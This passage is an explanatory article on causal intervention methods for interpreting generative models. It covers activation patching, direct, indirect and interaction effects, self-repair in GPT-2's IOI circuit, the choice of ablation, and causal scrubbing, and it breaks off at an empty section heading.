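# Evaluating causal interventions for interpreting the internals of generative models

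## Changing a model's internal state to see what it does

A generative model is a program, almost always a neural network, that produces new text, images or other data resembling the examples it learned from. Nobody writes the rules it follows. Instead, training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the output is good. A person can inspect every weight without learning how the model arrives at a particular word or picture. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain how it does so. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe the field's aim as a complete specification of what a network computes, possibly as explicit as pseudocode. One of its main tools is the causal intervention, in which a researcher changes part of the network's internal state while the network is running, leaves the rest alone, and measures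 the effect on the output.

### Three kinds of generative model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Many of the best-known intervention experiments use GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It is weak by current standards, but small enough that a researcher can test every part of it in turn.

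A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns by compressing data and rebuilding them. Its encoder takes an image and returns a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, called latent dimensions, usually by giving a mean and a spread for each. The model draws one point from that distribution, and the decoder turns the point back into an image. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises latent distributions that stray from a standard bell curve. After training, the decoder can produce new images without the encoder, from points drawn from the bell curve. Designers often hope that individual dimensions will correspond to single properties of the image, such as size or colour.

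A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. In training, engineers add varying amounts of random noise to images, and the network learns to estimate that noise. To make a new image, the software starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the network's estimate, commonly over tens of steps. A text prompt often guides each step. Because the same network runs many times per image, an experimenter has to choose the step at which to intervene as well as the place in the network.

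### Activations and the residual stream

An activation is a number, or a vector of numbers, that the network computes between input and output. Activations change with the input, unlike weights, which stay fixed once training ends. The network computes activations in layers, each of which takes the results of earlier layers as its input.

Language models such as GPT-2 are transformers, a design that keeps one running vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own; every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. A layer has two parts. The first consists of attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions: each head computes a set of weights over the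 current and earlier tokens and brings across a mixture of what it finds there. The second part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at one position at a time by way of many single-number units called neurons. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$ is

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

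where $a$ is the summed output of the attention heads and $m$ the output of the MLP. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so 144 heads in all, and its residual stream holds 768 numbers per position. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard function turns the logits into probabilities.

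Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can replace one attention head's term with another vector, keep the other terms as they are, and let the later layers compute from the new total. A component is any part of a network that can be changed separately in this way, such as a head, an MLP layer, a neuron or a latent dimension in a VAE.

### Why a correlation is not enough

Suppose a researcher records a model's activations on thousands of sentences and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from them whether a sentence repeats a name. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model's prediction may not depend on it. If no later layer uses the pattern the probe found, the output would be the same without it. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) raised this objection to probing in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, and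 added that it is hard to separate what the probe has learned from what the model has learned.

Changing the input reveals somewhat more. In an example from the same paper, a GPT-2 model given the prompt "The nurse said that" assigns a probability of about 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she". Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes these to 31.5% and 2.4%. The noun plainly affects the pronoun, but this experiment doesn't show which parts of the network are responsible.

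Vig and colleagues borrowed a method from the statistics of cause and effect to study a model's internals. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) considers a drug that causes headaches, which patients treat with aspirin, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. To measure how much of the drug's benefit comes from the aspirin, one would withhold the drug and give each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken on the drug. But nobody can find out that amount without giving the patient the drug, and the patient then no longer counts as untreated. Neural networks avoid this problem because a researcher can run the same weights on both inputs. The researcher records the value of a neuron or head, which corresponds to the aspirin, on each run, and then reruns one input with that component set to its value from the other.

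### Activation patching on one sentence

The most common form of this experiment is activation patching, and its most common test case is indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied this task in GPT-2 small, using the example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives a matched input whose right continuation is "John". The experiment takes three runs of the model.

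1. In the clean run, the model processes the original sentence, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the counterfactual run, it processes the altered sentence, and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, it processes the altered sentence again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the value from the clean run. Everything downstream recomputes from there.

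The usual score is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues measured a mean of 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, and the right name scored higher than the wrong one in 99.3% of them. The mean probability of the right name was only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to words other than the two names. The logit difference leaves those words out and measures only the choice between the names.

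TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a worked notebook for a software library of that name, applies the procedure to eight sentences of nearly the same form. The average logit difference is 3.55 in the clean runs and −3.55 in the counterfactual runs. (The mirror image is no discovery: each sentence's counterfactual is another sentence from the same eight, with the right answer reversed.) The notebook then puts every patched run on a common scale:

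$$\text{score} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{counterfactual}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{counterfactual}}}$$

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. If a patch makes the two names equally likely, the logit difference is 0 and the score is 3.55/7.10, or 0.5.

Researchers can patch the whole residual stream one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, the clean vector at the second name recovers nearly the full score, and clean vectors elsewhere recover almost none of it. At layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the final token, "to", where the model makes its prediction. The early-layer result follows from the set-up, because the two sentences differ in a single word and restoring that word at the input recreates the clean run. The shift to the final token is the informative result, because it shows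 where to look for the heads that move the information.

Patching detects components that carry the difference between two inputs and misses whatever the inputs share. In the same experiment, every position before the second name scores exactly zero, because the sentences are identical up to that point and GPT-2 computes each position only from that token and earlier ones. Yet the model gets the name "Mary" from the first clause. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use this selectivity to isolate particular mechanisms. Patching into "The Colosseum is in" from "The Louvre is in" picks out the parts that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence picks out the parts that register the language. The online essay *how to think about activation patching* explains that any input sets off many mechanisms at once, and a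 closely matched pair holds most of them constant.

Placing clean values in a counterfactual run, as above, is called denoising. The reverse, placing counterfactual values in a clean run to see what breaks, is called noising. Researchers can use both kinds of experiment to identify a circuit, a subset of components and connections said to produce the behaviour. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues contains 26 heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer later heads away from the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the other name to the output. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the IOI task because the answer is a single token, the prompts vary in controlled ways, and there is an existing circuit to compare against.

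Two other tasks recur in this literature. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) uses the greater-than task, which checks whether GPT-2 small gives higher probability to endings above 32 when completing a prompt like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The subject-verb agreement task tests whether a model gives higher probability to the verb form that matches the subject in number, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) examines this task with mediation analysis.

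### What a seed fixes

Papers often report that a result is stable across seeds. A seed is the starting number from which software generates a sequence of random numbers, and "stable across seeds" means different things depending on what those numbers control.

A training seed sets the initial weights and the order of the training data, so changing it produces a different model. In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025) trained six kinds of VAE on five datasets with three seeds per combination, for 90 training runs. A sampling seed sets the random choices made when a trained model generates one output, such as the starting noise in a diffusion model, the point drawn from the latent distribution in a VAE, or each token chosen in a language model. The IOI experiment has no sampling seed because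 the researcher reads the logits directly, without sampling a token.

An analysis seed determines which examples or control components the researcher draws. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) studied GPT-2 Medium on a task that asks for the colour of one of three objects, which the model gets right 49.6% of the time. When they blocked certain heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about what guessing among three colours would give. To test whether blocking any heads would have the same effect, they repeated the intervention on randomly chosen heads from the same layers, with three seeds, and accuracy was 49.9%, give or take a point. The control is convincing, but all three seeds were run on a single set of weights, so we can't tell from them whether a second GPT-2 Medium, trained afresh, would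 have such heads.

### A short history

Pearl's 2001 paper defined direct and indirect effects for nonlinear systems, as well as effects along chosen sets of paths. In 2020, Vig and colleagues applied these ideas to language models, treating neurons and attention heads as mediators of gender bias. Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022. They added random noise to the subject of a factual sentence, then restored internal states one at a time. In GPT-2 XL, they attributed much of the recovery of the original prediction to middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token. Later that year, Wang and colleagues devised path patching, which passes a change only along selected connections. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to any set of paths and related it to Pearl's definitions. In 2025, Roy and colleagues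 applied patching and mediation analysis to VAEs.

### Questions to ask of a reported effect

A claim such as "attention head 9.9 accounts for 40% of the behaviour" (an invented example) is ambiguous unless it specifies which effect the researchers measured. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical component that works only when two earlier components both supply the right signal. Restoring just one of the two (denoising) achieves nothing, while breaking just one (noising) ruins the result, so the two methods would lead to opposite conclusions about the same component.

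The measured effect of an intervention can depend on the comparison used. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated the factual-recall experiment on GPT-2 XL with two kinds of altered input. The MLP effects peaked clearly around layer 16 when they added random noise to the subject, but the peak was hardly visible when they swapped in a different subject. The scale matters too. An effect of 40% is large if the gap is seven logits but trivial if it is a tenth of a logit, and in a VAE the size of an effect depends on how far the researcher pushed the latent dimension.

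An ordinary patch alters everything downstream of the component, so the 40% may reach the output directly or through a dozen later heads. Tests on new examples can show that the figure holds for this model, but only retrained models can show that training tends to produce a head with this role. The researchers would have to search each retrained model for that head, since nothing in training ties the role to the same position in the ninth layer.

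## Direct, indirect and interaction effects

Four runs of a model are enough to define the effect of one component. Here $a$ is the clean input, $a'$ is the counterfactual input, $Y$ is the output score, such as the logit difference, and $M(a)$ is the value the component takes when the model processes $a$. The two ordinary runs give $Y(a)$ and $Y(a')$. A noising run uses the clean input but holds the component at its counterfactual value, which gives $Y(a, M(a'))$. A denoising run does the reverse and gives $Y(a', M(a))$.

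### Five effects from four runs

| Effect | Formula | What switches from counterfactual to clean |
|---|---|---|
| Total (TE) | $Y(a) - Y(a')$ | The whole input |
| Pure indirect (PIE) | $Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$ | The component, while the rest stays counterfactual |
| Pure direct (PDE) | $Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a')$ | Everything except the component |
| Natural indirect (NIE) | $Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$ | The component, while the rest stays clean |
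| Interaction (INT) | $Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$ | (NIE minus PIE) |

An indirect effect goes through the chosen component, and a direct effect goes through the bypass, which is every other route from the input to the output. For an attention head, the bypass includes the residual stream and the other heads in the same layer.

The pure effects and the interaction add up to the total effect, as one can check by writing them out:

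$$[Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')] + [Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a')] + [Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')] = Y(a) - Y(a')$$

In the sum PIE + PDE + INT, the two patched scores cancel, as do two of the three copies of $Y(a')$, so TE = PIE + PDE + INT. Similarly, NIE = PIE + INT. Suppose the clean run scores 4, the counterfactual run 0, the denoising run 1 and the noising run 2. The total effect is then 4, the pure indirect effect 1, the pure direct effect 2 and the interaction 1. A researcher who used denoising would correctly report that the component accounts for 25% of the behaviour, and one who used noising would correctly report 50%, because only noising includes the interaction in the component's effect.

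### Names and signs

Papers use the same name for different quantities, so readers have to check the formula in each one. Pearl used "natural indirect effect" for the denoising quantity. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) calls that the "pure indirect effect" and keeps "natural" for the noising quantity, a convention from epidemiology that the table above follows. The "causal indirect effect" in *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) is a denoising effect on the probability of the right token, with the head's average over clean runs as the patch. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses "total effect" for the result of replacing one layer's output in an otherwise normal run. In the terms above, that is a natural indirect effect with its sign reversed, because the paper subtracts the normal score from the patched one. Several mediators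 create more variants, and *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* uses digits to tell them apart, as in "natural-110 indirect effect".

Pearl had already proved that direct and indirect effects don't simply add up to the total effect in nonlinear systems. In his theorem, the total effect equals the indirect effect of a change minus the direct effect of the reverse change. In a linear system, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effect, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. Epidemiologists later isolated the term missing from this sum in nonlinear systems. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the same four-term formula as the table, under the name "mediated interaction".

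### Two toy networks

Suppose a network receives either 0 or 1. A component and the bypass each copy the input, and a final unit combines the two copies. The clean input is 1 and the counterfactual input is 0. The results depend on how the final unit combines the copies.

| Final unit | PIE (denoising) | NIE (noising) | PDE | INT | TE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: 1 only if both copies are 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
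| OR: 1 if either copy is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Average of the two copies | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

In the AND network, denoising raises the component to 1 but leaves the bypass at 0, so the output stays at 0. Noising lowers the component to 0, and the output falls from 1 to 0. In the OR network, denoising the component raises the output to 1, but noising it leaves the output at 1 because the bypass is still 1. The interaction of −1 corrects for double counting, since the component and the bypass can each produce the whole effect alone.

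*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an AND case from medicine that Pearl and Mackenzie devised. A drug activates proteins in the body and then attacks the disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero by Pearl's definitions, although the treatment works.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether a component's clean value is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it. Necessity and sufficiency both depend on the state of the rest of the network. For example, a component in an OR network is sufficient when the bypass has failed, but unnecessary when the bypass works.

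"Sufficient" also needs care for a second reason, which Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". The counterfactual input consists of random words. Noising the head, the neuron or either word breaks the behaviour. Only the neuron restores it under denoising, because the neuron's clean value comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel". Earlier components can therefore still matter when denoising a later one restores the behaviour. Noising finds every part of this circuit, while denoising would find every part of an OR circuit. Researchers seldom know beforehand which kind of circuit a model contains, so it is safer to run both.

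### Self-repair

Researchers found OR-like behaviour in language models before anyone measured interaction. When Wang and colleagues disabled the three name mover heads in the IOI circuit, other heads began to supply the missing name, and the logit difference fell much less than expected. They called eight of these heads "backup name movers". They suspected dropout was the cause, since this training technique randomly switches off parts of a network and so might encourage redundancy.

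McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family, so dropout is not a necessary cause. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced one layer's output with its value from other prompts and measured how this changed each later layer's contribution to the logit of the model's top choice. When they replaced a middle layer's output, changes in later layers offset about 70% of the loss. Some of this came from later attention layers, which contributed more than before. The rest came from late MLP layers that normally lower the top choice's logit and lowered it less after the intervention. The name "Hydra effect" refers to the growth of new heads, so it doesn't describe the change in the MLP layers, which replaces nothing.

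*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) moved from whole layers to single attention heads, and from factual prompts to ordinary text, in several model families. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as a head's direct contribution to the correct logit minus the drop in that logit when they disable the head. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the network have repaired 0.3. They found self-repair in every family they tried, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. For the same head, it could be negligible on one token and larger than the original contribution on another.

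Part of self-repair comes from LayerNorm, a normalisation step that divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the transformer computes its logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so LayerNorm scales up what remains. Rushing and Nanda attribute roughly 30% of self-repair to this step, but regard the figure as a rough indication. They also doubt that backup heads are a separate kind of component, because the same heads copy names on ordinary text when nothing is disabled. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that in the IOI task, 39% of the repair after the name movers were disabled came from two "negative" heads, which normally lower the correct name's logit.

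More recent evidence suggests that layers adjust to one another even when nobody intervenes. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream and found that each layer tends to reverse part of the previous layer's contribution. They saw this in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they removed it, the next layer often pushed in the missing direction. GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern, so its interaction effects may not be typical of newer models.

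### What makes interaction large

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction depends on how far the change of input moves the component, how far it moves the bypass, and how curved the rest of the network is. Let $\delta_M = M(a) - M(a')$, let $\delta_B$ be the corresponding change in the bypass, and let $\Psi$ be the function that turns the residual stream at that point into the output score. The four runs place the stream at the corners of a parallelogram $P$ with sides $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$. The NIE is the change in $\Psi$ along one side, the PIE is the change along the opposite side, and INT is the difference. Writing each change as an integral gives

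$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B, \qquad |\text{INT}| \le K\,\|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|$$

The matrix $\bar{H}$ holds the second derivatives of $\Psi$, averaged over the parallelogram, and $K$ is the largest absolute second derivative of $\Psi$ along any direction at any point in the parallelogram. In the AND network, $\Psi$ is the product of two coordinates, its mixed second derivative is 1, and both displacements have length 1, so INT is 1, which equals the bound. If $\Psi$ is linear apart from a constant, its second derivatives are zero, so the interaction is zero however different the inputs are.

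The paper then measured both effects for every attention head and compared the two rankings with Spearman's $\rho$, which is 1 when the rankings agree and near 0 when they are unrelated.

| Task and counterfactual | Model | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, one word changed | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
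| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, three new names with none repeated | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, three new names with none repeated | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The two IOI rows for GPT-2 small differ only in the counterfactual. The rankings agree more when the prompts are closer, as the bound would suggest. In six IOI heads with various roles, the interaction also grew roughly in proportion to how far the patched value was moved from clean to counterfactual.

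The low correlations somewhat overstate the practical disagreement. Spearman's $\rho$ gives every head equal weight, and most heads have very little effect. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the heads ranked 32nd and 62nd by pure effect differ by 0.005 logits. Someone looking for a circuit needs to know whether the heads near the top change rank.

Vig and colleagues assumed no interaction after finding that the two effects were nearly equal across attention heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this to the closeness of the prompts, which differed in a single pronoun. This explanation fits the bound, but a correlation of 0.603 on a gender-bias task from Vig and colleagues' work suggests that the assumption doesn't generally hold on that task.

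Interaction is usually close to zero in transformers compiled by Tracr, which translates short programs into transformer weights. Researchers use these models to test circuit-finding methods. Out of 129 such programs, 99 had an interaction below $10^{-5}$ for every component and every input pair. Tracr stores each variable of the program in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation uses only the variables it needs, so one calculation rarely uses both the component and its bypass. Good results on these models are therefore little evidence that a method can handle interaction.

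### What each ranking misses in the IOI circuit

The IOI circuit allows a more concrete test because Wang and colleagues had already assigned a role to each of its 26 heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran 1,000 prompt pairs on GPT-2 small with the three-new-names counterfactual. The ranks below are among all 144 heads, from the most positive effect to the most negative. Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

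| Head | Role | PIE (rank) | NIE (rank) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| 8.6 | Steers later heads away from the repeated name | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
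| 4.11 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) | 0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

Noising underestimates the heads that write the answer. Head 9.9 restores more than 2.5 logits on its own in a counterfactual run, yet disabling it in a clean run lowers the score by only 0.29. Four backup heads that resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th by pure effect but between 15th and 128th by natural effect. Heimersheim and Nanda had reasoned that self-repair is only partial, so an important component should still show up under noising. Head 9.6 is a counterexample, because disabling it improves the score. It falls to 142nd by natural effect, partly because the ranking uses signed values. Ranked by absolute size, it would come ninth, and a researcher would notice it but conclude that it does harm.

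Denoising misses eight of the nine heads that detect the repeated name. Noising ranks all nine between 2nd and 26th, but by pure effect only head 5.5 makes the top 26, and the others fall as low as 139th. These heads stand in an AND relation to later heads, because their output is useful only if later heads can act on it. In the counterfactual run, the prompt has no repeated name and the rest of the network is in the wrong state to use the signal, so restoring a single detector has almost no effect.

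### Disabling several components together

Circuit studies usually disable heads in groups, and the effect of a group is not the sum of its members' effects. For two components $A$ and $B$, define the cross-interaction as the loss from disabling both, minus the loss from disabling $A$ alone, minus the loss from disabling $B$ alone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues generalise this to any set $C$:

$$\text{loss}(C) = \sum_{M \in C} \text{NIE}(M) + \sum_{T \subseteq C,\ |T| \ge 2} \text{xINT}(T)$$

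The second sum has one term for every subset with at least two members. For the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, that is 67,108,837 terms, which cannot be calculated from single-head scores.

The cross-interaction has the opposite sign to INT. If $A$ and $B$ form an AND, disabling either one already loses everything, so the joint loss is 1 rather than 1 + 1, and the cross-interaction is −1. If they form an OR, it is +1. The MLP layers that GPT-2 small uses for the greater-than task include a positive case. Disabling MLP 1 lowers the score by 0.374 and disabling MLP 2 lowers it by 0.517. Disabling both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum, because each layer partly compensates when only the other is disabled.

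Replacing the 26 heads of the IOI circuit with their counterfactual values lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. In 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, replacing all the heads gave the smaller drop. The effect of the other 118 heads therefore depends on whether the circuit is intact. Replacing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by about 1.1 when the circuit has already been replaced, so in that case they were pushing the output towards the wrong name. The usual faithfulness test replaces only what is outside the circuit, so it would measure the 1.44 drop and miss the reversal.

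Cross-interactions also complicate the account of backup heads. If a head takes over from the name movers, its effect should grow when they are removed. But for three of the four backups that most resemble name movers (10.10, 10.1 and 9.0), the effect changes by 0.02 at most, so the name movers alone do not account for the negative interaction of these three heads. The effects of other heads change more, with head 10.2 rising from 0.05 to 0.31 and head 11.2 going from −0.36 to +0.24. The largest change among the reported heads is in the negative head 10.7, from −1.25 to +0.27. This agrees with *Copy Suppression*, in which much of the repair came from suppression heads.

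### Is interaction a diagnostic?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should measure interaction and learn from it rather than try to remove it. They take this view from Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), who objected in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* to treating interaction as a statistical nuisance. In one of Ikram and VanderWeele's examples, acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, which can lead to cancer. They assume for simplicity that the inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so it causes cancer only while the reflux continues, and the whole effect is interaction. Radiation that damages the gonads, by contrast, causes infertility even after the exposure ends, which is a pure indirect effect. A doctor could therefore use the size of the interaction to tell reversible damage from irreversible damage.

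The argument is convincing as far as it concerns error. Interaction in a neural network is calculated exactly from four runs, so it isn't measurement noise, and subtracting it would drop eight of the nine detector heads from the top 26. A large interaction shows that no single number describes the component on those inputs.

Interaction is much weaker as a diagnostic of what a component does. The duplicate-detecting heads and the negative name movers both have positive interaction, but they relate in opposite ways to the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. Disabling one of these steering heads makes the duplicate-detecting heads matter less and the negative name movers less harmful. Only the pairwise tests distinguish the two cases. Part of any interaction may also come from the normalisation step rather than from how the heads divide the work.

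A small interaction does not show that a head's effect is independent of other heads either. Head 11.2 has an interaction of 0.002, the smallest of any backup head, although its effect shifts by 0.60 when the name movers are removed. The swapped-names counterfactual makes the two IOI rankings nearly agree, partly because it hides a mechanism. Both versions of the sentence contain a repeated name, so all four of the circuit's induction heads, which help to detect the repetition, rank outside the top 26 under noising. One of them, head 5.5, ranks second with the other counterfactual.

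Matching interaction patterns to roles was possible because Wang and colleagues had already worked out those roles by disabling heads in groups. In a model without such labels, the two effects are better used to decide which heads to study next. Measuring both for each head of GPT-2 small takes 288 patched runs per prompt pair, compared with 10,296 to disable every pair of heads. If the two effects differ greatly for a head, its partners are worth finding. A head with a small gap may still have a partner that the chosen inputs did not disturb.

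## Choosing the comparison input and the output score

Before running a patching experiment, the researcher has to choose a value to replace a component's activation and a score to summarise the change in the output. Either choice can make the same component look important or irrelevant.

### What replaces the activation

Take an invented component that outputs 11 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 9 when it is singular. Later layers choose the verb by checking whether the value exceeds 10. On a plural sentence, a researcher could replace the 11 in any of these ways:

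| Replacement | New value | What the effect measures | What stays uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Dependence on the whole output, including the part that never varies | Zero may be far from any normal value |
| Dataset mean | 10 | Dependence on whatever varies between inputs | The mean may be a value that never occurs |
| Gaussian noise on the input embeddings | Unpredictable | Dependence on the words under the noise | How much information survives, and what else breaks |
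| Resampled example | 9 or 11 | Dependence on whatever varies, using real values | The other input brings information of its own |
| Matched counterfactual | 9 | Dependence on one chosen difference | Everything the two prompts share |
| Optimal constant | Fitted | The smallest loss possible without input-specific information | Anything that holds for every input in the dataset |

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for an activation. If later layers rely on a component that outputs 10 for every sentence, zeroing it will break the model even though the component's output carries no information about the subject.

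Noise is convenient because it requires only one prompt. In causal tracing, researchers usually set the noise's standard deviation to three times that of the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. With slightly less noise, the model may still give the right answer.

Matched prompts are more precise, but each pair traces only what differs between its two prompts. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of letter counting, uses three counterfactuals for "The number of a's in apple is". One changes the word to "ada", another changes the letter to p, and the third changes both. A component that registers which letter to count should show no effect when only the word changes. Similarly, Zhang and Nanda detected at most one of the IOI circuit's three name mover heads when they altered the second mention of the repeated name, but they found all three with almost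 every technique they tried when they altered the two names in the first clause.

### Optimal ablation

Good counterfactuals are hard to write for broad behaviours, because the two prompts should match token by token. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a replacement that needs no second prompt. They distinguish two ways in which a replacement can do damage. It can delete information that later layers need, or it can "spoof" them by supplying false information. In the example above, a value of 9 does both, since it removes the evidence that the subject is plural and indicates that it is singular. To keep spoofing as small as possible, they hold the component at the constant that does least harm on average:

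$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\, L\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the set of task inputs, $M(x)$ is the model's normal output, $M_A(x,a)$ is its output with component $A$ held at $a$, and $L$ measures the distance between the two outputs. There is no formula for $a^*$, so researchers find it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the component's mean and trains for at most 1,000 steps.

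No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower expected loss than the best constant. If a method draws replacement values at random, independently of $x$, its expected loss is an average of the losses from individual constants, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them. This applies to zero, mean and resample ablation, but not to matched counterfactuals, because their values depend on the input.

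On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation of the median component caused 11% as much loss as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. By Li and Janson's argument, any loss above that from optimal ablation is spoofing. Optimal ablation's ranking of components was also the closest to the counterfactual method's, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation and about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling.

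Causal tracing can also use an optimised constant in place of noise. In GPT-2 XL, adding noise to the subject lowered the probability of the right answer from 30.6% to 12.3%, while replacing the subject with an optimised constant lowered it to 8.7%. Restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the last token then recovered up to 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, compared with up to 20.2% with noise. For layers that seemed unimportant, the recovery was closer to zero with the constant than with noise.

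The least damaging constant is the wrong choice for some questions. If every sentence in $D$ had a plural subject, the best constant for the invented component would be 11, and the component would appear to do nothing. Optimal ablation also makes circuits look better. With 1,000 connections kept and the rest disabled, the best IOI circuit had 32% lower loss under optimal ablation than the best one under counterfactual ablation, and 88% lower than under resampling. Similarly, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that the original IOI circuit reproduced less of the model's behaviour when everything outside it was replaced with resampled values rather than means. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the ablation method is reported with it.

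### Causal scrubbing

Resampling can also test a complete explanation of a behaviour. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, starts from the idea that an explanation implies which activations a researcher can swap without changing the behaviour. The procedure has four steps.

1. State which features of the input each component uses, and which earlier components supply them.
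2. Working back from the output, choose for each component a random other input that agrees with the original on those features.
3. Replace the component's activation with its value on that other input. Components that the explanation calls irrelevant get values from unrestricted random inputs.
4. Compare the loss of the scrubbed model with that of the original.

Heimersheim and Nanda's imaginary "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit is a simple example. The proposed explanation is that a neuron requires both "Nobel" and "Peace" as inputs, the first through an attention head and the second directly. To test this, the researcher takes the head's signal from a prompt with "Nobel" followed by a random word, takes the signal for "Peace" from a prompt with a random word before it, and fills the rest of the network with values from unrelated text. The explanation passes the test if the model still predicts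 "Prize".

Researchers usually report results as the percentage of loss recovered, where 100% is the original model's loss and 0% is the loss when the inputs are unrelated to the answers. Vague explanations score too well on this scale. For example, the claim that every component uses the entire input scores 100% because it allows no swaps, even though it explains nothing. The average can also hide errors that cancel out, since the scrubbed model may do better than the original on some inputs and worse on others.

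### Turning outputs into a recovery score

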